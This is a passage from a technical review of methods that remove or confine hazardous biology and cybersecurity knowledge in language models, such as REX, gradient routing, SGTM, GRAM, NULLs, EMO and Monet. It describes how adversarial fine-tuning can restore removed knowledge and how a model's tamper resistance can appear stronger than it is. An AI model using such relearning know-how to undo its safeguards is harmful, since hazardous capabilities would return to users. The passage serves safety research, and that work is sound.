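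A second test from the same laboratory gave similar results. *Safin-1.5* (2026) applies REX to Safin-1, a model with an added memory system, and uses one set of 16 experts per layer for both biology and cybersecurity. Safin-1 also descends from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (*Safin-1*, 2026), so the test adds little evidence about other designs. Removing the added experts lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 82.6% to 36.2%. Accuracy rose to 40.8% after fine-tuning with the added experts attached, and to 64.0% after fine-tuning without them. The cybersecurity score fell from 58.3% to 29.5% after removal, then rose to 32.5% after fine-tuning with the experts attached and to 41.8% after fine-tuning without them.

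Safin-1.5's developers then gave the full model a round of safety training against successful jailbreaks and deleted the added experts again. The resulting public version scored 43.7% on biology and 33.2% on cybersecurity. A developer can therefore keep updating the model without bringing most of the knowledge back into the public version. But the biology score rose at each stage, from 36.2% to 40.8% to 43.7%, and it is unclear where it would level off after many updates.

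### Attacks missing from the tests

Jin and colleagues removed life-science material from the fine-tuning data, so most of the ability Qwen3.5 regained in going from 32.4% to 63.0% must already have been in the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that sharing a topic with the forgotten material has only a limited effect on such recovery, and that similar sentence structure matters more.

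The same choice of data makes the test a poor simulation of an attack, because someone who wants a model's help with a pathogen would fine-tune it on biology. Neither REX study reports a test that does this. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on mixtures with different shares of the forbidden material and found that the models recovered more when the share was larger. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how many tokens of medical text a model needs before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model. The same measurement on a REX model would give an estimate of how much text an attacker would need.

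Such a test would also have to distinguish restored facts from newly taught ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) does this by fine-tuning on 80% of the forgotten facts and testing on the other 20%, chosen to share as little information as possible with the rest. For a model unlearned with RMU, this fine-tuning raised accuracy on held-out cybersecurity questions from 28.7% to 54.6%. If a REX model's accuracy stayed low in the same test, that would be much better evidence of removal than the existing results.

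The training was also limited to 500 steps (250 million tokens at 500,000 per step), with one learning rate and one random seed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that the best safeguards withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning when outside teams test them, though their developers often report resistance to thousands of examples. No outside team appears to have tested REX.

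Even slow relearning would not prove that the knowledge was gone. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that two models can give identical answers and still respond differently to training, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, doubling one matrix and halving the next may leave the output unchanged but alter the effect of each training step. The study reports that this kind of change, made with little computation, gave the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* the same apparent resistance as the filtered one. It therefore makes sense to try several learning rates and training methods before concluding that a model relearns slowly.

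The REX studies are also limited by measuring hazardous knowledge only through multiple-choice accuracy. The far smaller filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* still scored 39.9% on WMDP-Bio, partly by ruling out implausible options. The REX version of Qwen3.5 scored 32.4% before fine-tuning, although it is much stronger in general and still answered 67% of MMLU's biology and health questions correctly. This low score suggests that RMU disrupted how the model processes these questions, in addition to removing any facts. Testing the model in cloze format and having it write full answers would help show how much hazardous knowledge remains.

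## Confining labeled knowledge to removable modules during pretraining

REX has to separate knowledge that pretraining has already mixed together. A developer training a new model can try to prevent the mixing by labeling the training text and choosing which parameters may learn from text with each label. If only a small, removable part of the network learns from virology papers, deleting that part should leave a model much like one never trained on them. Labels are never complete, so much of the research is about where a model stores what it learns from unlabeled dangerous text.

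### DEMix layers

The most direct approach is DEMix layers (Gururangan and colleagues, 2021), which give each domain of the training data its own expert in every layer and run text from a domain only through that expert. According to *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), disabling an expert approximates a model that was not trained on its domain.

A DEMix expert for a small domain has little text to learn from, and no other feed-forward block runs beside it, so it must also learn basic language skills from that text. Using children's stories, Roland and colleagues measured a compute ratio of only 0.18 for DEMix on the topics it was supposed to keep, where 1 would match an ordinary model. Even on general stories, which made up most of the data, the ratio was 0.25. These low ratios may be partly due to DEMix making all experts the same size.

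Missing labels cause a different problem. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model with one expert for a forget set of stories and another for everything else. Unless they labeled every story in the forget set, deleting the forget expert made the model better at predicting those stories. The other expert had trained on the unlabeled forget stories and on a much larger set of general stories, so it predicted forget stories better than the forget expert did.

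### Gradient routing and absorption

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced, lets the whole network process a text but limits which parameters learn from it. Training works backwards from the prediction error to find how each value inside the network contributed to it. Gradient routing multiplies each step of this calculation by a weight that depends on the training example:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

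Here L is the prediction error, v is a value inside the network, u runs over the values computed directly from v, and α_vu is the weight the developer sets for this example. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting α_vu to 0 blocks learning along the path between v and u.

Cloud and colleagues tested the method on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story containing a word such as "tree" or "forest", a fifth of the data. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers and directed learning from words typical of those stories into the new neurons. For the most typical words, the weight on the original neurons was negative, so training pushed the original neurons away from predicting those words. After training, they deleted the added neurons and repaired the model with 64 other stories.

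When every forget story was labeled, removal by data filtering best withstood retraining on 64 forget stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing worked better than filtering both before and after that retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the remaining stories, more so as more text was routed.

The researchers attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Training on labeled examples first builds features for the subject in the reserved neurons. These neurons are also active on unlabeled text about the subject and help predict it. That leaves a smaller error for the rest of the network to correct, so it learns less about the subject. DEMix cannot benefit from this effect because its forget expert never runs on unlabeled text.

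Evidence from a larger model is less clear. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words, including "virus" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text from the WMDP collection and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages, so the deletion damaged the whole model. After a short repair on web pages and retraining on two biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher than at the start on biology and 0.03 higher on web pages. Excluding the 20 routed words hardly changed the biology figure, so the effect extended beyond them. However, retraining on only two texts is a very weak test of relearning.

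### SGTM and mislabeled data

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed where the blocking happens. The original method blocks the error signal as it passes back through the reserved layers, which also distorts what earlier layers learn. It still lets forget text update the matrices that carry each block's output. Their version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), calculates all gradients normally and then sets those of the protected parameters to zero. It reserves some attention heads as well as feed-forward neurons, and treats text according to its label:

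| Label | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | Whole network | Reserved part |
| Confidently not forget | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
| Uncertain | Whole network | Whole network |

To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained models on stories in English and Spanish and then removed Spanish. They defined leakage as

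$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss}}{\text{unlabeled Spanish tokens in SGTM training}}$$

For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled, and was lower in larger models across the tested range of 8 to 64 million parameters. But two languages share few words, which makes them much easier to separate than dangerous and harmless virology.

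A more realistic test used Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. An automatic classifier assigned each article one topic, and the researchers reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows what fraction of an ordinary training run's compute would be enough to reach the same loss.

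| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1% | 4–5% | 4–5% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 62% | 93% | 33% |
| General knowledge | 95% | 110% | 115% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because the researchers kept the amount of training fixed and replaced the dropped articles with others. SGTM removed the most biology, probably because it also kept the biology in medical articles out of the rest of the network. But it also removed far more medicine and chemistry than the weak filter did, so a developer who wants to keep ordinary medicine might reasonably prefer the weak filter.

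The removal was hard to reverse. Regaining an ordinary model's loss on biology took fine-tuning on 92 million biology tokens, about two thirds as many as the original training data contained (roughly 137 million). It took 13 million tokens after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. Some of this resistance may come from the SGTM model being slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtered models that had the same general loss, it did about as well as the weak filter.

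Access control also requires the model to be good at biology before the deletion, and strict isolation failed to achieve this. With the reserved part still in place, the model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary run with 15% of the compute. Letting biology text update more of the network raised that figure to 70%, but deletion then reduced it to 12%, compared with 1% under strict isolation. A developer therefore has to trade better biology performance before deletion against more complete removal.

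### How GRAM works

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, lets one model have several removable subjects and makes this trade-off adjustable. It gives each feed-forward block of a dense model a large core and a small auxiliary module for each restricted subject. The block's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i \ge 2} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

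where h_in is the token's vector, E_1 is the core, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. All modules share the attention layers and the rest of the network, which count as part of the core.

Each training batch has one label, and the label determines what runs and what learns:

| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, sometimes with one random module | Every part that runs |
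| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module always, core sometimes |

Each part has its own optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, so a module that is not used in a batch does not change. To remove virology knowledge after training, the operator sets the virology module's m_i to 0 or deletes its weights.

Three settings control how well this isolates a subject. One of them, auxiliary spread, is the probability that the core learns from a specialized batch. In the children's story experiment, raising it from 0 to 1 improved the compute ratio on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With a spread of 1, the ratio on removed topics reached 0.97 after relearning, leaving almost no isolation.

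Core robustness is the probability that a random module runs on general text. When this probability was zero, the core performed well alone (0.98) but worse with a module switched on (0.87), because the modules had never processed general text. When a module always ran on general text, the core came to depend on it, and its performance alone fell to 0.79. Intermediate probabilities gave about 0.93 with or without a module.

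The third setting, the auxiliary factor, determines how often training draws specialized batches. Drawing them more often trains a module more on its subject but leaves less training on general text.

Roland and colleagues used an auxiliary spread of 0.5 for dual-use data, so the core learned from about half of the virology batches. The core can therefore learn some virology, but the knowledge still collects in the module, presumably because the module learns from every virology batch and is active whenever the core learns from one. Once the module predicts the specialist terms well, little error remains for the core to correct.

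### Labels in place of a router

The final version of GRAM has no learned router and does not route individual tokens, although an earlier conference abstract by Roland and colleagues called the method a "gradient-routed mixture-of-experts". The label of each batch selects the module during training, and the operator selects it afterwards. Because GRAM separates knowledge by label rather than by learned routing, its success is not evidence that the experts in Qwen or DeepSeek hold separable subjects.

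GRAM's core resembles a shared expert because it processes every token. A developer could in principle use a whole MoE model as the core and attach labeled modules to it. The core's routers would then adapt to vectors that the modules had changed, so removing a module might change how the core behaves. The GRAM and SGTM experiments do not test this because they use dense models. Shilov and colleagues list the lack of MoE models among the limitations of their work.

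Cloud and colleagues combined gradient routing with a learned router, but only in a toy problem. They trained an agent to reach one kind of square in a small grid and avoid another, using two experts and a router that weighted their outputs. When a label identified the square the agent had reached, they updated only the matching expert and trained the router to select it. The experts kept their roles even in situations without labels. With labels for 5% of squares, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

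### Children's stories

The first GRAM experiment used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues made four topics removable, including alien encounters and bygone eras, and trained a model with 26 million parameters. They compared it with five filtered models, one trained on the other 44 topics and four that each added back one removable topic. The experiment tested whether a single GRAM training run could reproduce all five.

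They also tested two ways of branching from a model trained only on general stories: fine-tuning a full copy for each topic, and using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small adapter made of a pair of narrow matrices for each large one. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The table gives average compute ratios over three runs.

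| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM came within about 0.02 of filtering on every measure. The removed topics still had a ratio of 0.77 because the other stories teach most of the same language. LoRA's figures are lower partly because the model is weaker, as shown by its score on general stories, which is also about 0.1 lower. DEMix has the lowest score on removed topics only because it learned little overall.

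Retained and removed topics remained separated with more modules. As Roland and colleagues raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20, retained topics stayed at about 0.9, while removed ones rose from roughly 0.65 to 0.74. The total amount of specialized text was fixed, so each module had less text to train on.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on real text. The general training data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, scientific papers and code. The four removable domains were virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers, and code in the programming language Lisp. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the data. Lisp stood in for a company's private code because it is rarer than mainstream languages. Each module had 49 million parameters, and its layers were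 a tenth as wide as the core's.

GRAM again approximated all five filtered models using about as much training compute as one of them. With the virology module on, the compute ratio on virology papers was about 0.98, and general performance stayed close to that of the ordinary model. In sample sentences, switching off a module raised the loss mainly on specialist terms such as "latency" and "fission", and hardly at all on grammar. As a module's output was raised from zero to full strength, performance on its subject gradually returned and general performance did not change, which also suggests that the core does not rely on the module.

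In the small relearning test described earlier, the researchers trained on the 512 passages from each domain up to 200 times and kept the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The passages amounted to 1.3% of the domain's training text, so an attacker with a full collection of virology papers would have about 80 times as much text.

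The filtered models also only approximate models that lack the targeted knowledge, because texts were labeled by the dataset they came from. An educational web page about viruses therefore counted as general text for every method, including filtering. The experiment tests whether GRAM can isolate what virology papers add to such pages, not whether the model lacks virology altogether.

### LoRA does nearly as well

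In this setting, LoRA adapters matched GRAM and filtering. They also have a practical advantage, since a developer who already has a well-filtered model could add adapters for trusted users without pretraining again. This is possible because the core finishes training before any labeled dangerous text is introduced.

The training procedure matters more than the module's shape. At 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and trained small feed-forward modules with the LoRA procedure. The two shapes gave similar results within each procedure. Roland and colleagues caution that their tests favor LoRA, because each domain is small and an adapter may not have the capacity to learn from much more text.

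GRAM worked better than LoRA when several subjects were on at once. Its four modules allow 16 combinations, and virology performance was the same with all four on as with the virology module alone. Switching on all four LoRA adapters made performance worse in every category. GRAM's result is surprising because it never ran more than one module at a time in training. Core robustness may help, since it trains each module to run on text outside its subject without doing harm, but Roland and colleagues say they do not yet have a clear explanation.

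### Training with half the labels missing

The methods differed more when the labels had errors. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from a random half of the training text and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabeled text as general, while GRAM ran every module on it and updated all the weights. The researchers also had to shrink the modules from roughly 10% of the width of an ordinary feed-forward block to 1.25%.

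| Method | General text | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Absorption would explain the result. Training on the labeled half makes the virology module good at virology, so much of the learning from unlabeled virology papers happens in that module.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering. A real developer would train a classifier on the labeled half and use it to find most of the dangerous text in the other half. GRAM has a clear advantage only on text the classifier would miss. That text would tend to be unusual, such as a protocol inside a discussion thread or a paper that avoids the standard terms, and it might activate the virology module less than a typical paper does. Roland and colleagues name such non-random label errors as an open question. The Wikipedia test of SGTM comes closer to this situation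 because its label errors came from a real classifier, but the labels covered whole articles in broad subjects.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

In the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The amount of general text increased with model size, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and the four domains together stayed at 1% of that amount. At each size, they compared GRAM and LoRA with a single filtered model that kept only virology.

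All three methods kept general text and virology near the level of the ordinary model, but on the removed domains they fell further behind it as model size increased. A small model mostly learns how language works, which it can learn from any text, while a large one also learns details of a field that general text does not supply. In one GRAM run at 200 million parameters, removed domains still had a compute ratio of 0.69. The conference abstract on the earlier version, which went up to 2 billion parameters, gives 30% for removed capabilities.

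Resistance to relearning also increased with model size, but the test became easier to pass because it always used about 0.5 million tokens per domain. That was more than a fifth of the virology text in the smallest model's training data and about 0.2% of the virology text in the largest model's. A fairer test of scale would increase the attacker's data as well.

GRAM's unusually high score for virology at 5 billion parameters is probably an artifact. Roland and colleagues ran the 2- and 5-billion-parameter models only once, and at 5 billion they also changed how they combined different kinds of batches into one weight update. In a separate test at 200 million parameters, that change raised GRAM's score on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11. To compensate for the old procedure, the researchers had trained the smaller models on specialized text three or four times as often, and they kept that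 extra exposure at 5 billion.

A more important point for safety is that all these ratios compare a model with an ordinary one of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms. A large model without its virology module could predict virology papers better than a small model that trained on all of them. If danger depends on a model's absolute ability, a widening gap between it and its full version does not by itself make larger models safer.

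### From a pretrained model to a usable one

The GRAM and SGTM experiments measure how well a model predicts the next token. Shilov and colleagues say their models are too small for WMDP to give meaningful results. Loss usually tracks ability, but we can't tell from a compute ratio of 0.3 whether a model would help with a laboratory protocol, because a few decisive facts contribute almost nothing to the average loss on a paper.

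A pretrained model also needs instruction tuning before people can use it as an assistant, and Roland and colleagues have not worked out how to do that with GRAM. Tuning with the modules on may teach the core some of what they contain, while tuning with them off may change the core so much that the modules no longer work with it. REX has a similar problem. Its developers fine-tune with the removable experts attached, but some knowledge leaks back at each stage.

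Some knowledge may not be separable. Because hacking relies largely on general programming skill, deleting a module may remove the specialist vocabulary and facts found in cybersecurity papers but leave most of the model's hacking ability. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation of such capabilities may be impossible with any method. They have not verified GRAM at frontier scale, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

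### NULLs: millions of removable sources

GRAM needs a separate module for each subject, which would be impractical for a million subjects. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) introduces NULLs, a concurrent method that lets sources share neurons. In the main experiment, each feed-forward layer has 500 neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. The title of each Wikipedia article seeds a random number generator, which picks 100 neurons from the pool for that article. With about 6 million articles, each pool neuron is assigned to about 75,000 of them, but any two articles share only 1.25 pool neurons on average.

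The always-on neurons, which all articles share, can also learn an article's facts. Ghosal and colleagues argue that a fact found in only one article ends up stored in that article's own neurons, because far fewer other articles change those neurons during training. Once those neurons predict the fact, training no longer pushes the shared neurons to store it. GRAM can instead stop specialized text from updating the core, and Roland and colleagues expect this to isolate a subject better.

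Ghosal and colleagues removed an article from their 1-billion-parameter model by running the model with the neurons of the most similar other article. They tested whether the model gave the correct answer to a question a higher probability than plausible wrong answers. Facts found only in the removed article mostly disappeared, while facts found in several articles survived. A model retrained without the article showed the same pattern. Two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO, damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

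This precision would be a drawback for removing virology. Basic facts about dangerous viruses appear in many papers, so removing the papers one by one would leave those facts in place. The developer would have to define virology as a single source before training. Ghosal and colleagues tested this approach by treating the seven Harry Potter books as one source, mixed into web text that they had sorted into 5,000 clusters. With the books' neurons off, the model predicted the books no better than a model that had never seen them. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on part of the books, the models learned the rest at about the same rate. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed NPO within 10 steps.

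These experiments disable neurons but leave their weights in the model, so an open-weight release would require deleting them permanently. In the Wikipedia model, deleting one source's neurons would also remove about 1.25% of every other article's neurons. That loss is probably tolerable, but about 55 such deletions would remove half of the neurons in the pool.

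## Training experts to group by subject without labels

GRAM and similar methods need someone to choose the removable subjects before training and label the text that belongs to each. Labeling a whole training corpus is expensive, and many documents fit several subjects or none. The choice is also hard to revise. A developer who reserved a module for virology cannot use it to remove toxicology if that later becomes the greater worry. *EMO* (2026), a post by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announcing a model of that name, raises similar objections to designs that train experts on predefined domains, including Ai2's own FlexOlmo.

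EMO and Monet use no subject labels. Groups of experts form as a by-product of training, and a researcher finds out afterwards which experts process which subject.

### One pool of experts per document

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, rely on the fact that the tokens of one document usually share a subject. An ordinary router lets each token choose from all the experts in a layer. During EMO's training, the router first picks a pool of d experts for the whole document, and every token must choose its experts from that pool. If p_t(i) is the probability that the router gives expert i for token t, and the document has T tokens, the pool D contains the d experts with the highest average probability:

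$$D = \text{top-}d \text{ experts by } \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(i), \qquad \hat p_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in D} p_t(j)} \ \text{ for } i \in D$$

Experts outside the pool get a probability of zero, and each token goes to the k experts with the highest rescaled probabilities.

Suppose a layer has four experts, a pool holds two, and each token uses one. The router gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 for the first token of a two-token document, and 0.10, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.15 for the second. The averages across the two tokens are 0.30, 0.325, 0.25 and 0.125, so the pool is A and B, which have the highest averages. The first token goes to A. The second would have gone to C, but C is outside the pool, so it goes to B with a rescaled probability of 0.78.

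Training with a fixed pool size makes the model work well only at that size. In a trial on 130 billion tokens with the pool size fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts per subject, but only 33.6% with all of them. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore draw the pool size at random for each document, from 8 up to all 127 routed experts. That raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

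Load balancing can push a document's tokens out of their pool of experts. If a batch contains one document and the router spreads its tokens evenly over 32 of 127 experts, the usual balancing loss is about 4, compared with 1 for an even spread over all 127. Wang, Bhagia and Min instead count each expert's tokens across many documents, so different documents can use different pools as long as all the experts are used overall. Counting over only a few documents made training unstable. A single training sequence would also be too small, because a sequence of 8,192 tokens holds only about five documents on average, according to *MoE Routing Testbed*.

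### Keeping a fraction of the experts

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and each token uses eight. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more at a falling learning rate. They also trained a standard MoE model of the same design on the same data. With all experts available, EMO scored slightly higher than the standard model on MMLU and up to 1.9 points lower on the other four groups of tests.

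Wang, Bhagia and Min then sorted MMLU's questions into subject categories, ranked the experts for each category by average router probability on sample questions, and kept only the top ones. The table gives their reported accuracy, in percent, without further training. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU: standard | MMLU: EMO | GSM8K: standard | GSM8K: EMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
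| 128 (all) | 42.4 | 42.8 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 30.8 | 41.4 | 2.4 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 36.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 |

The researchers report that keeping 25% of the experts lowered EMO's score by about 1 point and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3, compared with 10 and 15 points for the standard model. On MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, EMO kept 84% of its above-chance accuracy with an eighth of its experts, while the standard model kept none. One sample question, preceded by a few solved examples, was enough to find a good subset of experts. The ranking method also made little difference, since EASY-EP gave similar results.

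EMO's subsets also compare well with small models trained from scratch. In the 130-billion-token runs, after fine-tuning, EMO's 32-expert subsets scored 38.5% on MMLU, compared with 37.1% for a standard model built with only 32 experts.

The standard model's collapse may not be typical of ordinary MoE models. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept most of its score on a mathematics test after careful pruning of three quarters of its experts. It is larger and far better trained, so EMO's advantage could be smaller at that scale.

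### Subjects instead of word types

To see what the experts had in common, Wang, Bhagia and Min took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 training documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their router probabilities. The standard model's clusters matched word types such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's matched subjects such as health, news reporting, and US politics and elections. According to Ai2, nearly every token of a health article falls into EMO's health cluster, while the article's largest cluster in the standard model is for possessives and definite articles.

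EMO's training forces the tokens of a document to share experts, so we would expect them to share a cluster. Different documents on one subject also share a cluster, which is more informative because the training objective does not refer to subjects. A second analysis covered 20 million web documents in 24 categories. In the standard model, most pairs of categories used similar experts, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 (1 means identical proportions). In EMO, the similarity was mostly below 0.4, and related subjects were closer than unrelated ones. The early layers of both models showed little division by subject, so a plan to disable EMO's experts would probably have to concentrate on the later layers.

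### Adding the objective late

Few developers will pretrain a large model again to get separable experts, so Wang, Bhagia and Min also started from the standard model after its first trillion training tokens and applied the document pools only during the final 50 billion.

| Experts kept per layer | Standard | Pools in the last 50 billion tokens | Pools throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.4 | 42.3 | 42.8 |
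| 32 | 30.8 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| 16 | 24.6 | 35.4 | 39.9 |

The researchers stress that training with pools from the start works better on most tests, but introducing them late gained about three quarters of the benefit on MMLU with less than 5% of the training. This is encouraging for using small subsets of an existing model, but less clearly so for removal. A trillion tokens of ordinary training had already distributed knowledge among the experts, and the 50 billion tokens of training with pools may have made some experts sufficient for a subject without erasing it from the others.

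### Monet's very small experts

Monet, the design by Park and colleagues with 262,144 experts per layer, takes a different approach. If each expert is small enough, it may cover a single concept, and a researcher can then assemble a subject from thousands of them. Storing that many separate experts would take about 17 billion parameters per layer in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Building every expert from two shared halves reduces this to about 34 million. In the simpler of its two versions, the expert made from halves i and j computes

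$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\, \sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

Here U_i and b_i belong to the first half, V_j and c_j belong to the second, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Separate routers weight the two sets of halves, and an expert's weight is the product of its halves' weights. One extra loss encourages even use of the halves. Another penalizes the router for dividing a token among many halves instead of clearly preferring one.

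Unlike the EMO study, the Monet study includes removal tests. Park and colleagues sorted MMLU into 14 domains and assigned an expert to a domain if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other. They then disabled each domain's experts in turn. For comparison, they also tried OLMoE and an ordinary dense model of similar size to Monet. No OLMoE expert met the twofold rule, so they disabled the experts that were most often the top choice for a domain. In the dense model, they suppressed the neurons most specific to it. Averaging their results over the 14 domains gives these changes in accuracy, in points:

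| Model | Domain targeted for removal | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Monet, 1.4 billion parameters | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| OLMoE | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Dense model, 1.3 billion parameters | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Monet's removals were much more selective, but their effects were small. Disabling the biology experts lowered biology accuracy from 40.5% to 35.8%, a loss of 30% of the margin above chance. Health lost 24% of its margin and history lost 15%, even though history had the most experts. Chemistry fell to chance, but it had started less than 5 points above it. Some domains also have few questions, so the 4-point drop in engineering amounts to only six questions out of 145.

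The effect may be small partly because only about a third of Monet's experts met the rule for any domain. The other two thirds stayed active in every test and could still supply much of the knowledge. Scores in neighboring subjects also fell by more than the averages. Disabling the biology experts lowered the health score by 1.9 points, and disabling the chemistry experts lowered the biology score by 2.4 points.

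The effect was much larger for programming languages. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code and measured the share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passed. Removing the Python experts cut this share from 31.6% to 1.1% in Python and lowered it by an average of 1.1 points in five other languages. Removing the PHP or Lua experts also cut that language's share to below 2%, but removing the JavaScript experts lowered JavaScript's share only from 30.4% to 21.3%.

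The model probably did not forget how to solve the problems. In the researchers' examples, the model without its Python experts answered Python prompts with shell commands or the beginning of a C program. It may have lost the ability to write in Python but kept its general programming skill, which would explain why its performance in other languages barely fell. Dangerous virology has no syntax of its own, so this result is weak evidence of how well virology would separate from the rest of biology.

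In a third test, Park and colleagues disabled the 4.1% of experts whose activity correlated most with toxic text. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic completions, the chance of at least one in 25 attempts fell from 93% to 77%, and average scores on general tests did not change. Some of these experts respond to single words such as "idiot", so part of the drop may come from lost vocabulary.

All three tests disable experts without deleting any weights, because the experts share their halves. Park and colleagues report no relearning test.

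### Whether the remaining experts lack the subject

EMO's main experiments, like those on pruning, test whether the experts kept for a subject are enough to handle it, not whether the discarded experts could handle it too. If both the health experts and the news experts have learned how a certain virus spreads, a model with only the health experts can answer a question about it, but the full model could still answer after the health experts were removed.

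Several features of EMO make such second copies likely. The random pool size averages about 67 experts, so many documents on virology can each train more than half of a layer's experts. Experts that mostly process news can also learn virology from a report about an outbreak. Every document also trains the attention layers and the shared expert, and nothing in the objective discourages storing a fact twice. Roland and colleagues could leave half of their text unlabeled because the labeled half had already trained a particular module on each subject, but EMO has no labeled text to start this process.

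EMO may handle virology badly if the experts most preferred for it are removed. The pool always includes a document's most preferred experts, so EMO never trains on virology without them. When Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only randomly chosen subsets of experts, which usually lack most of a subject's preferred experts, performance quickly fell to chance as the subsets got smaller. But these subsets also lack most of the other experts, so the drop doesn't show which missing experts mattered.

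Even if the knowledge were concentrated, deleting it could harm other subjects. Keeping 32 experts for each of the 16 MMLU categories means filling 512 places from 127 routed experts, so each expert belongs to about four subsets on average. Deleting all 32 biology experts would then remove experts from many other subjects' subsets. With 16 experts per category, each expert would still belong to about two subsets on average.

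Wang, Bhagia and Min propose disabling subsets of experts, but neither their main experiments nor their appendices test this. They suggest switching off experts for spam, gambling or adult content in applications for children, exposing biomedical knowledge only under certain conditions, and using expert activity to monitor a model. Their closest test uses MMLU's miscellaneous "other" category, where EMO's subsets did worse than small models trained from scratch. They take this as evidence that the groups hold localized capabilities. The test measures what a subset can do, so it does not show what the remaining experts lose when that subset is disabled. No follow-up study appears to have tested removal.

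### A removal test for EMO

An outside team could run the missing test, because Ai2 released EMO along with the matching standard model and the training code. The team would use one set of documents to find the virology experts and another to compare the full model, the model with only those experts, and the model without them. If the model without them still handles virology nearly as well as the full model, those experts were sufficient but the knowledge was not confined to them.

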